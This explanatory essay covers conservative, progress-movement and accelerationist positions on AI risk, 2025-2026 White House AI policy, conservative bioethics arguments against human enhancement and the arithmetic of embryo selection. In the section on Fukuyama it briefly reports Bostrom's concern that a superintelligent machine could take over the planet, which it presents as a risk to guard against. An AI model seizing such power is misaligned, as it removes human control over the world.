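# Conservative and National-Conservative Positions on AI Risk, Compared with Progress-Oriented and Accelerationist Views

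## The groups on the right that disagree about AI

The coalition of American conservatives that returned Donald Trump to the presidency in January 2025 disagrees about artificial intelligence (AI). Its technology investors and founders want the United States to build AI as fast as it can, for economic growth and for an advantage over China. Its nationalists, populists and religious conservatives fear what AI will do to work, children and family life, and they distrust the few companies that build it. People outside the right have joined both sides. Researchers who think AI could cause a catastrophe have found conservative allies, and writers who study economic progress share many aims with the technologists. Most of the evidence is American because the dispute took shape inside an American governing party. The main exception is the Catholic Church, whose teaching on AI comes from Rome.

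A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values its makers intend. This is hard because developers train a model on examples and rewards instead of writing rules for its behavior, and they cannot fully read what it has learned. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Trump has tried to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and the White House's *Lead the World in SI* uses "SI" to mean AI. The president's phrase therefore covers ordinary chatbots, which the researchers' term does not.

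### The movements

National conservatives put nation, religion and family before free markets and individual choice. The political philosopher Yoram Hazony chairs the foundation that organizes their NatCon conferences, which began in 2019. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has spoken at several of them. At the 2025 conference, speakers attacked AI and its makers.

The populist right is the part of the Trump coalition that speaks for working-class voters against business, technology and government elites. It overlaps with national conservatism, but its arguments start from class. Its loudest voice on AI is Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. In September 2026 Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both called for more oversight of AI (Hale, 2026, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*). Such pairings are no longer rare. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*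 mentions an AI bill on which Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren took the same side.

Religious conservatives base their politics on religious teaching. Those active on AI are mostly Catholics and evangelical Protestants. One of them is Brad Littlejohn, a Protestant writer who advises the Alliance for a Better Future, a socially conservative group that works on AI policy.

The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials who support the Trump coalition and want companies to build AI quickly with little regulation. Its members include David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's AI adviser, and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

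Accelerationists think that humanity should expand AI's abilities as fast as possible and that attempts to slow it do more harm than good. They are not a voting bloc, and people can hold this view without being on the right. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* describes them as one pole of opinion in Silicon Valley, regarding safety concerns as overblown and government as a nuisance. Andreessen is again the usual example because of his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto," which, according to Prospect, attacked "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" by name. The physicist Guillaume Verdon helped found the online branch called effective accelerationism.

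The progress movement is calmer and more academic. Its writers and institutes study how to speed up scientific and economic progress, and many of them accept some safety policy as part of that work. The economist Tyler Cowen and the software entrepreneur Patrick Collison named the movement and set out its program in a 2019 essay that called for a science of progress.

AI safety is the research and advocacy that try to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, including the loss of human control over it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, is one prominent voice. Vox reported that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes AI could wipe out humanity unless companies and governments guide its development carefully, yet Anthropic still builds frontier models. Much of the field's early money came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation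 to try to do the most good. The field is divided. Gage's *AI Factions*, a field guide to the politics of AI, contrasts the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and his allies, who want to shut development down, with Anthropic and the funder Coefficient Giving.

Members of these groups often mean different things by the same word, such as "safety." AI safety researchers use it to mean preventing human extinction. To Trump's base, Gage observes, it means protecting children, and to the tech right it is a pretext for regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep rivals out. Support for "AI safety" in a poll or petition is therefore hard to interpret.

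### Skeptics, techno-optimists and the middle

Luke Nicastro proposed a simpler classification in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, published in The American Conservative in August 2026. He sorts conservatives into three camps by what they want done about AI, regardless of which movement they come from.

The skeptics come mostly from the religious and populist parts of the right. They see more danger than opportunity in fast development. They fear it will eliminate jobs, rebuild the economy around large technology companies, give a tiny elite vast and unaccountable power, and harm families and towns. Many of them remember what globalization did to factory workers from the 1980s onward and expect a repeat. Catholic social thought has shaped others, who welcomed Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Bannon calls the outcome they fear "technofeudalism", the rule of wealthy technology interests over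 ordinary Americans. Littlejohn compared AI development to a runaway train and told Nicastro, "Even the technology's builders can't tell us where this is going." The skeptics also include Hawley and two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah.

The skeptics' proposals address only some of their fears. They want to limit minors' access to chatbots and restrict the building of data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI. They propose little about jobs, which worry them most. Nicastro gives the plausible explanation that the labor question is uncomfortable for any Republican.

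Techno-optimists expect AI to bring cures for terrible diseases, new sources of energy and much faster growth, and they believe the United States could lose a race with China if it hesitates. So they favor heavy investment in infrastructure, as little regulation as possible, and preemption, meaning a federal law or action that stops states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. They tend to treat the interests of the biggest American AI companies and chipmakers as the interests of the country. Nicastro places Sacks, Andreessen and Dean Ball in this camp, and describes Ball, a former Trump official who moved to OpenAI, as perhaps its most eloquent spokesman. The camp is the smallest, but it has money, energy and people in high office.

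Everyone else, including the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans, is in the middle. These politicians favor business and growth and dislike regulation, much as the Chamber of Commerce does, but they will listen to complaints about technology. Some, such as Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, seem to have weighed the competing interests, while others have not thought much about AI. They usually side with the techno-optimists and make small concessions. For example, they ask data center operators to pay extra for electricity or generate their own, but decline to back the skeptics' tougher bills.

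The relative sizes of the camps are one writer's judgment rather than a count. Nicastro calls the camps broad tendencies with fluid borders and internal disagreements, and points out that the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendly to AI, gained influence in Washington partly by speaking to all three. The scheme describes politicians, donors and writers better than it describes voters. Most Americans expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, and most want it regulated. Some surveys find conservatives slightly more favorable toward AI than liberals, and others find almost no difference between the parties.

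Some conservatives are hard to place in Nicastro's scheme. The American Conservative's *The Right Needs AI Realism* argues for building AI because a retreat would hand the future to rivals. It also argues for keeping accountable officials in charge of high-stakes decisions, auditing AI wherever it is used to exercise public power, and getting the consent of towns that host data centers. It rejects a new safety bureaucracy. This position lies between the scheme's two poles, but it is worked out, while Nicastro's middle group consists mostly of people with weak convictions.

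People in the same camp disagree on two issues. The first is the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, support it, while the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, two think tanks that are otherwise friendly to AI but hawkish on China, oppose it. The second is whether the government should own part of the AI companies. Nicastro found supporters and opponents among both the skeptics and the techno-optimists. R&D World reported that in June 2026 Trump told journalists that officials would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake.

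### Three questions the right has not settled

In *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht had already explained in 2025 why the chip dispute splits people who otherwise agree. Leicht noted that the Biden administration restricted the spread of advanced chips abroad to win the AI race, with approval from many on the right, and that Sacks then scrapped the restrictions for the same purpose. Republicans all talked about winning the AI race, he argued, but they meant at least four different things by it.

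| Kind of victory | Policy it calls for | What winning looks like | Where Leicht finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | A locked-down, government-led project | Decisive military supremacy | Implied in work by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and others; rare in the administration |
| Diplomatic | Open market at home, exports used as leverage | A lasting lead that wins concessions abroad | The Biden-era chip rules |
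| Economic | Free development and few export limits | Growth from selling chips and AI services | Sacks |
| Cultural | Cheap or freely available American models | A world that runs on American systems and values | Andreessen; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta |

Some of these versions are compatible. A company might sell its best model at a high price and give away a slightly weaker one. But the diplomatic and economic versions conflict directly, because selling a chip to China today earns money but gives up leverage. Leicht expected more conflicts of this kind as models gained military value.

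The second disagreement is over how much job loss to accept in exchange for progress in AI. AI companies work mostly on models that carry out complex tasks independently, so rapid progress also disrupts work. Republican leaders had mostly denied that this would happen; Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that his main economic concern was "not people losing jobs en masse." Leicht thought this denial would fail once office jobs began to disappear. He expected a hasty backlash as the most likely result, since a party of economic populism can gain more votes by protecting jobs than by making good technology policy. The tech right's donations and its strong influence on the thinking of officials such as Vance worked against such a backlash, as did security hawks' view that AI is a strategic lead too valuable to risk. Leicht saw no standard the party could use to decide between these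 competing pressures.

The right also has to decide whom to trust with AI. Many conservatives still resent the large technology firms for suppressing right-wing speech, but small firms cannot replace them because frontier models need so much capital and talent. Government control would conflict with the right's commitment to small government, and it would reach into private life in a way that control of nuclear power does not. This soon became a practical problem when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its product be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a vendor that might withdraw its product over its own views on safety. *The Right Needs AI Realism* argues that private firms should have no veto over the state, but that the state should not use its purchasing power to erase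 ethical limits.

### Who has held AI policy since 2025

Trump named Sacks his part-time "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. As a special government employee, Sacks could serve at most 130 days a year and did not have to sell or disclose investments, though conflict-of-interest rules still applied, Fortune (2024) reported. The techno-optimists' program became policy almost at once. Trump's first AI order, of January 23, 2025, told officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models, and the AI Action Plan of that July treated AI as a race, mainly with China, that a hands-off policy would win, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The plan bore the names of Sacks, science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, in his second role as national security adviser. Sriram Krishnan, another Silicon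 Valley figure in the White House, helped shape it.

Sacks left the post in March 2026, when his permitted days ran out, and became co-chair with Kratsios of the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). He remained influential. On May 21 Trump was about to sign an order under which AI companies could voluntarily show frontier models to the government before release. More than 60 Trump allies had urged him to go further and make testing and approval compulsory. R&D World reported that Sacks, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk telephoned Trump hours before the ceremony to argue that the order's 90-day review window would slow American companies in their competition with China, and Trump called off the signing. A near-identical order followed within weeks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced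 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stressed that the order did not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models.

Officials less attached to the tech right then took over much of the work. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Krishnan planned to leave at the end of June to start an outside institution on AI policy. Also in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of two of its models. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing regime, which the new order had disclaimed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also gained influence and clashed with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued Sacks and Krishnan's approach, including the push for preemption.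 In July, Chris Fall resigned after three months as head of the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) found no stated reason.

By September, Trump and his staff seemed to be heading in different directions on AI. Senior officials had been meeting almost daily to plan possible guardrails, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (Hindustan Times, 2026), while Trump dismissed most concerns as fearmongering (Hallas, *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, 2026). Sacks, now outside the White House, went further and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had set off the new calls for reform (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

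Trump responded by reaching a voluntary accord with AI executives and, on October 4, announcing a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Bessent joined it. The Associated Press noted that the force would consult religious organizations and consumer groups as well as companies, and would report to Trump and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

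Wiles held that post for another month. Days after Republicans lost control of Congress in the November midterm elections, Trump gave it to Stephen Miller, then the deputy chief of staff, as Whisnant (2026) reported in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*. Accounts differ on how much this matters for AI. In June, Axios reported that Wiles was not usually involved in daily AI policy. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, written after the change, portrays Wiles as the undisputed coordinator of AI policy for the previous eight months, which would mean Wiles took over the job at about the time Sacks left it.

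## The conservative case against human enhancement, from the bioethics council to embryo selection

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as aging, low ability and death. Human enhancement means using medicine, genetics or devices to raise abilities above normal rather than to cure disease. Senator Josh Hawley attacked transhumanism at the 2025 NatCon conference, but conservative writers had already worked out most of the case against it between 1943 and 2004, with cloning, drugs and genetic engineering in mind.

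### Lewis on power over nature

The literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis asked in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) who actually gains power when people speak of man's conquest of nature. His examples were the airplane, the radio and the contraceptive. A passenger who pays for a flight has no power of his own, because the people who own the planes can refuse to carry him, and he may also find himself under a bomber. Contraception gives the living a power over people who do not yet exist. Lewis's argument runs as follows:

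1. Any power over nature is in practice a power that some people hold over others, with nature as the instrument.
2. Control over heredity and upbringing gives earlier generations power over later ones.
3. If one generation could make its descendants whatever it pleased, it would rule everyone who came afterward, and only a small minority of that generation would do the ruling.

Lewis concluded that a complete conquest of human nature would mean the rule of a few hundred people over billions. He objected to that power itself, not just to abuses that better morals could cure. Public ownership of the technology would not help much, since it would only hand the power to a government or a majority.

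Lewis also argued that people with the power to design human morality would have no moral standard to guide them. He used the Chinese word *Tao* for the basic moral rules that he thought all the great traditions share. Teachers in the past handed on rules that they also had to follow. The planners of the future, whom Lewis called Conditioners, would decide which moral beliefs to produce in people. They could not appeal to duty or goodness, because duty and goodness are what they would be choosing. They would have only their impulses to guide them, and these come from heredity, digestion and the weather, so the conquerors of nature would end up under its control. Lewis said he was not arguing for Christianity, and secular readers can accept every step of the argument.

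Hans Jonas made a version of the first argument, also warning that the living would hold their descendants in bondage. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and a leading defender of transhumanism, replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that later generations will have better technology than their ancestors, so they will be able to make themselves less intelligent or shorter-lived if they prefer.

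This is a good reply for enhancements such as a better memory or a healthier heart. It is weaker against the danger Lewis had most in mind, because people whose makers had also shaped their wishes would not want to undo the changes. The argument about standards is also limited, because Lewis allowed that people inside a moral tradition may revise it, as a great poet changes a language from within. Parents who want a child to have a good memory are still acting within morality, on ordinary ideas about what is good for children. Lewis's case therefore holds best against attempts to redesign people's moral motives, and gives little reason to oppose raising a particular ability.

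### Kass and the President's Council

Scottish scientists made 277 attempts to clone a sheep from an adult cell, and one produced a live lamb, Dolly. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), the bioethicist Leon Kass called for a ban on cloning humans. He granted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them, but claimed only that revulsion can be evidence. He argued that hardly anyone can fully explain what is wrong with incest between consenting adults or with eating human flesh, yet nobody thinks the horror is suspect for that reason. If widespread horror is evidence of a real violation, and most people feel horror at human cloning, then those who would permit it bear the burden of proof.

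Critics called this the "yuck factor." According to BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor*, they regard disgust as an evolved response to dangers such as spiders, and they want policy to rest on reason. Kass also gave no method for telling wise revulsion from prejudice, and many people once felt sincere revulsion at interracial marriage. His argument is therefore at most a reason to slow down and look for the violation.

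Kass did look for it, and the argument he found has lasted better. He argued that parents who conceive a child in the ordinary way pass on what they are and accept whatever child arrives, while people who clone a child choose its whole genetic makeup in advance. Because a maker is superior to the thing made, cloning would turn children into products of their parents' will, which Kass thought degrading "no matter how good the product." He added that in vitro fertilization (IVF) and the genetic testing of embryos had already started the change from begetting to making.

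Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher with no ties to American conservatism, had a related worry that children who knew someone had programmed their genes might feel less free. Bostrom answered that a person whose parents chose her genes has just as much choice over her life as a person who got them by chance, and more if the changes widened her abilities. His answer addresses harm to the child's freedom, but Kass objected to how parents regard a child they have specified, and showing that the child is happy and capable would not refute that objection.

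President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics in November 2001, with Kass as its chairman. Its main statement on enhancement, *Beyond Therapy* (2003), is more careful than its reputation suggests. The council said it was not condemning biotechnology or the wish for self-improvement. It considered the familiar worries about safety, fairness and unequal access but judged them secondary. It compared complaining that the poor will miss out on something dehumanizing to complaining that the food is contaminated and the portions are too small.

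The bioethics council's central argument is that people who recognize their talents and powers as gifts, not wholly their own doing, will be humble about redesigning them. But the council saw that this argument was incomplete, because "the giftedness of nature" also includes smallpox, malaria and cancer, and humility alone is not enough to decide which gifts to keep. The argument also needs the premise that something in human nature is good in itself, such as natural procreation, the cycle of growth and decline, or learning by effort. The council defended that premise more with examples than with proof.

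The council's best examples concern effort. Someone who practices facing frightening things can see how the practice leads to courage, while someone who takes a drug feels its effect without having done anything that would explain it. "A drug that induces fearlessness does not produce courage," the council wrote. It acknowledged exceptions, such as a drug that steadies a surgeon's hand but leaves the skill the surgeon's own.

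Bostrom replied to Kass that cancer and dementia are gifts people wisely refuse, and that human nature is also a source of murder, torture and racism. The council had conceded the same point two years earlier. It defeats any argument that something deserves protection simply because it is natural, but it does not settle whether particular parts of human life deserve protection.

The two sides also read Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* differently. Kass cited the novel as a picture of where mastery over human nature leads. Bostrom objected that Huxley's citizens are the opposite of enhanced, because a world government has deliberately stunted most of them. He defended individuals' freedom to choose or refuse enhancement and warned against the coercive state eugenics of the last century. The President's Council on Bioethics also worried about free choices. If most children take a drug to sharpen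 memory, parents who decline it may look negligent, and a football lineman who stays off steroids takes a beating from linemen who use them. Choices that are each hard to fault may together leave everyone worse off, and the freedom to refuse enhancement does little to prevent that.

### Fukuyama on equal rights

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who sat on the council, moved the argument from the family to politics. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he used the name "Factor X" for the essential quality that gives every human being a higher moral status than the rest of nature. Two years later, the magazine Foreign Policy asked several intellectuals to name the world's most dangerous idea, and Fukuyama chose transhumanism (*Transhumanism*, 2004). He argued that equal rights depend on a belief in a shared human essence that outweighs differences in skin color, beauty and intelligence.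 Since transhumanists aim to modify this essence, he thought equality might be their first victim. People with superior abilities might claim superior rights, and others would be under pressure to enhance themselves too. *All Too Human*, a discussion of these fears in the magazine In These Times, describes the extreme case, in which the enhanced regard themselves as natural aristocrats and the poor accept their place as the result of inferior DNA.

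Fukuyama also argued that nobody can foresee the result of changing a human trait, because good traits are tied to bad ones and changing one changes others. In his view, people incapable of aggression could not defend themselves, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love.

Bostrom (2004) argued in *Transhumanism* that the equality argument needs a third assumption, that only beings with the human essence can have intrinsic value and deserve equal rights. He thought this plainly false, because the welfare of some animals matters and a conscious visitor from space with a moral sense would have moral standing whatever her biology. If Fukuyama defined the essence more broadly, as the capacity for moral agency, the assumption would be defensible, but the argument would still fail because longer lives and better memories would not remove that capacity. A reply in the libertarian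 magazine Reason argued similarly that if engineers switched off a gene for suicidal depression, the people born afterward would be as human as the many who never suffer from it now.

This objection defeats Fukuyama's argument as a claim about what rights logically require, but he was also making a prediction, which is harder to dismiss. Bostrom observed that Western societies have extended full rights to women and non-white people without taking rights from anyone else. He expected a continuous range of modified and unmodified people rather than two hostile species, and noted that the tallest 90 percent of the population could already gang up on the shortest tenth but do not. However, differences in height are small and have little to do with power. Bostrom also accepted that discrimination could become a serious problem and that enhancements should be widely affordable.

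Bostrom made one exception to his general optimism, for a being or small group with enough ability to take over the planet. He thought superintelligent machines might raise that problem within decades. He wrote that anyone planning to launch such a machine should have to make a strong case that doing so is safer than the alternative. This put the burden of proof on the builder, as Kass had done for cloning.

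### The reversal test

Many objections to enhancement rest on the claim that its consequences would be bad on balance. Smarter people might get bored, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspected that such judgments often come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. One study they cited looked at California electricity customers, some with reliable service and some without. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of the customers with reliable service preferred what they had, and fewer than 6 percent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58 percent preferred their unreliable service.

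Under the test, someone who thinks that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences must also say whether lowering it would be good. Almost everyone says no, and so must believe that intelligence is now at a point where any small change, up or down, makes things worse. Few points on a curve are like that, so the person needs a reason to think this is one of them. Bostrom and Ord considered several reasons. Evolution may have found the best level, but it selected for reproduction on the savanna, not for welfare in a literate society. The transition may be difficult, but society would go through it once and keep the benefits. The outcome is uncertain, but it could be surprisingly good as well as surprisingly bad.

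They also described a harder version, in which a poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, but doctors can offset it with a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would put poison back in the water to prevent this, yet the result is the same as if doctors had enhanced a healthy population from the start. This version takes account of risk and the difficulty of adjusting, because a person who would leave the poison out has already weighed them.

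The council's members said that they did not consider the present average lifespan ideal, but they worried about much longer lives and would not want shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord reasonably replied that the council needed to justify stopping at the current average.

The test has limits, most of which Bostrom and Ord stated themselves. It weighs consequences and cannot fully answer objections based on duty. It is less conclusive about the very large changes transhumanists hope for, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain a best point. Equality can be a reason to oppose change in both directions, since raising or lowering the welfare of a person at the average makes a society less equal. Some critics also pass the test. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who thinks parents should be "open to the unbidden," seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits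 than they have now, so he has no special attachment to the status quo. The same is probably true of Kass, who regretted the genetic testing already under way. Clarke (2016) later argued that opponents of enhancement can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord had missed, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they supposed.

After these exchanges, a conservative can no longer argue simply from what is natural, from a human essence as the only basis of rights, or from a vague sense that more intelligence would do harm. Kass's premise about making children to a specification has not been refuted, though people who do not share his view of parenthood have little reason to accept it. The worries about who holds the power, and about choices that stop being optional once enough people make them, also remain. Fukuyama's point about linked traits is still a reason for caution,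 but it has to be checked for each trait.

### What embryo selection can do

Embryo selection is the form of enhancement that people can now buy. A clinic creates several embryos by IVF, takes a few cells from each and reads the DNA. Doctors have long done this to avoid diseases caused by a single gene. Intelligence and height depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, so the clinic uses a polygenic score to predict them. Researchers compare the DNA and traits of hundreds of thousands of people and weight each variant by how strongly it is associated with the trait. An embryo's score is the sum of the weights for the variants it carries. The parents use the scores to choose an embryo, and the clinic does not alter its genes.

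In 2003 the council's members thought that genetically engineered "designer babies" would remain a fantasy for the foreseeable future, but they did not dismiss embryo selection. They recognized that a dozen embryos would rarely include one with a good combination of many genetic variants. They doubted that elective use would spread soon, but allowed that a significant minority might adopt it if screening became cheap and automated.

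Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated the gains from embryo selection in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). With the polygenic scores available then, choosing the top-scoring embryo from a batch of up to about ten would raise IQ by an average of roughly 2.5 points compared with choosing at random. The gain grew slowly with the number of embryos and faster with the accuracy of the score. They also found that in large families with grown children, the child with the highest score for height was usually not the tallest.

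This is because the expected gain is about 15 × m × √(v/2) IQ points. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely scores spread. The share of the variance in IQ between people that the score accounts for is v, which is divided by two because genetic variance among siblings is about half that among strangers. The last term, m, is how many standard deviations the best embryo in a batch is above the batch's mean, on average, which is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

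| Share of IQ differences the score accounts for | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 20 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 4.4 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 20% | 5.5 points | 7.3 points | 8.9 points |

Going from ten embryos to twenty increases the gain by about a fifth. A score that accounts for four times as much of the variation doubles the gain. The 2019 estimate is close to the figures at the top left of the table.

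Real gains are likely to be lower than the table suggests. Scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because some of their apparent accuracy comes from the homes parents provide. They also work less well for people of non-European ancestry, whom the underlying studies mostly left out. Many couples have only a few usable embryos, and the one they choose may not lead to a birth.

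### What companies sell and where conservatives disagree

By 2025 several American companies were selling polygenic screening to IVF patients. Orchid charged $2,500 per embryo to sequence the whole genome and report disease risks. Nucleus Genomics introduced a $5,999 service that let parents compare up to 20 embryos on diseases, height, eye color and IQ. Herasight charged as much as $50,000 and also included IQ. Heliospect Genomics had made the boldest claim about intelligence. The Guardian reported in October 2024 that the company's staff had told prospective customers to expect a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. By the formula, a six-point gain would require a score that accounts for about 13.5 percent of IQ differences and works as well between siblings as between strangers. The best scores of 2019 fell somewhat short of that. The claim is not absurd, but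 customers should ask how accurate the score is between siblings before they believe it.

Gains of this size do not come close to the mastery that Lewis feared. Parents who choose among ten embryos are choosing among children they could have had anyway, and the score leaves most of the differences in IQ unexplained. Fukuyama's scenario also looks remote when the gain is a fraction of the usual difference between siblings, although a $50,000 price limits who gets it. The reversal test counts against objections to the extra IQ points themselves, since nobody proposes that parents pick the embryo with the lowest score.

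Kass's argument does not depend on the size of the gain. The council had noted in 2003 that testing a fetus leads to a yes-or-no decision, whereas testing a batch of embryos invites parents to look for the best one. It feared that parents would come to judge a child rather than welcome it, and thought that those who had selected for a talent would expect to see it. A gain of two or three IQ points would be enough to encourage these attitudes. A gain that small might even make the problem worse, because parents could pay for a clever child and get one no cleverer than they would have had by chance.

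Conservatives have taken both sides of the debate. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, published in the summer of 2026, listed a "new eugenics" in Silicon Valley among the signs that social conservatives had lost influence to technologists. Its premise was that a person is a finite body, born into a particular family, and that nobody can or should rewrite a person like code. It did not reject all genetic technology, and argued that laws and norms could steer breakthroughs in genetic engineering away from eugenics.

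Catholic teaching goes further and rejects IVF for any purpose, because the procedure separates conception from the sexual union of husband and wife and because clinics discard embryos. Pope Leo XIV, who discusses transhumanism in his encyclical on AI, inherits that position. Many evangelicals accept IVF for married couples but object to destroying embryos, and picking one embryo out of ten usually leaves several that no one will ever implant.

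Pronatalists take the other side. They regard falling birth rates as a grave danger and want people to have more children, and many belong to the tech right or are close to it. Malcolm and Simone Collins, two of the best-known American organizers, have said they used polygenic scores to choose among their own embryos. Supporters of embryo selection answer the charge of eugenics much as Bostrom did, by saying that the old eugenicists used state power to coerce people, whereas these parents choose for themselves. Trump has helped pronatalists indirectly with a February 2025 order that sought to make IVF cheaper and easier to get. The order did not mention choosing embryos for intelligence, but couples who have more than one embryo after IVF must decide which to implant first.

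## The accelerationist and progress-movement case for building fast

Falling birth rates, which alarm pronatalists, are also a premise in the case for building AI quickly. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) listed three sources of economic growth: population, natural resources and technology. Rich countries are losing population and natural resources are limited, so he concluded that only technology can sustain growth forever. Effective accelerationists and the progress movement also want faster building, but they give different reasons and want different things from government.

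### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth." In his account, a growing economy pays for research, welfare programs and national defense, while people in a stagnant one fight over fixed shares. He rejects the complaint that technologists keep the gains, citing economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2 percent of the value their technology creates. He wants to raise the whole world to American levels of energy use and then increase that a thousandfold, and he thinks the human population could easily reach 50 billion. He also denies that technology reduces employment.

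The historical part of this argument is strong, since technology is the main reason people are richer than their ancestors. But Nordhaus's figure describes how, on average, inventors and the public divided the gains from past inventions. It cannot show that a particular technology, built at a particular speed, will do more good than harm.

Andreessen makes a moral argument against slowing AI down. He expects AI to help find cures and to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so he argues that any slowdown will cause deaths, which he calls a form of murder. Murder normally requires intent, so the word is rhetoric, but people who die of a disease because its cure was delayed are real victims of the delay, even though nobody can name them.

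About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to roughly 6 million more deaths. But with about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 1,300. Whether someone should favor the delay on Andreessen's own terms therefore depends on whether they think both that AI might kill everyone and that an extra year of safety research would help. Andreessen doesn't make this comparison, because he lists "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

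The argument also works better against some delays than others. A rule that kept a diagnostic tool out of hospitals would directly cause the harm the argument describes, while a limit on training larger general-purpose models might not affect most medical tools. In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) asked who actually wanted to slow AI in medicine.

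Andreessen trusts markets to restrain power. He follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in arguing that central planners always lack the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among buyers and sellers. He also argues that a seller who serves customers badly loses them and must improve or close. He concludes that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels," and he lists both among his enemies, along with regulatory capture.

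Anyone who fears the AI companies will find the manifesto's appeal to market discipline its weakest part. Market discipline depends on new firms being able to enter, and few can raise the money to train a frontier model. Prices also leave out harm to people who are neither buyer nor seller, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a company's model. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly that accelerationists want to manage twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system, and that their faith in markets is more troubling than their faith in technology. An accelerationist can answer that downloadable models let small firms compete without training their own, and that heavy rules hurt startups more than large companies.

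Andreessen writes that the manifesto's enemies are ideas, not bad people. One of them is the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should not go ahead until its makers have shown it is safe. He claims that the principle's inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power, though scholars usually trace it to West German environmental policy of the 1970s. The best argument against the principle is that it accounts for the harm a technology may do but not the harm of going without it. Nuclear power is a fair example, because countries that stopped building reactors often burned coal instead. Andreessen would not put the burden of proof on the builder of any technology, whereas Kass and Bostrom each do so in one case.

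Conservatives can find much to like in the manifesto. Andreessen adopts what the economist Thomas Sowell called the constrained vision, which takes people as they are and distrusts utopian plans, and he says that abundance leaves room for religion. James Pethokoukis, who wrote *The Conservative Futurist*, said in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* that he had yet to find a word he disagreed with. But Andreessen also names "blind deference to tradition" as an enemy and calls control over nature a birthright, which is the ambition Lewis warned about. He praises technology as "the ultimate open society," indifferent to nationality and religion, whereas national conservatives base their politics on nationality and religion. Katherine Boyle, a partner at his firm, tried to reconcile the two sides in 2025 by proposing an alliance between technologists and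 defenders of the family.

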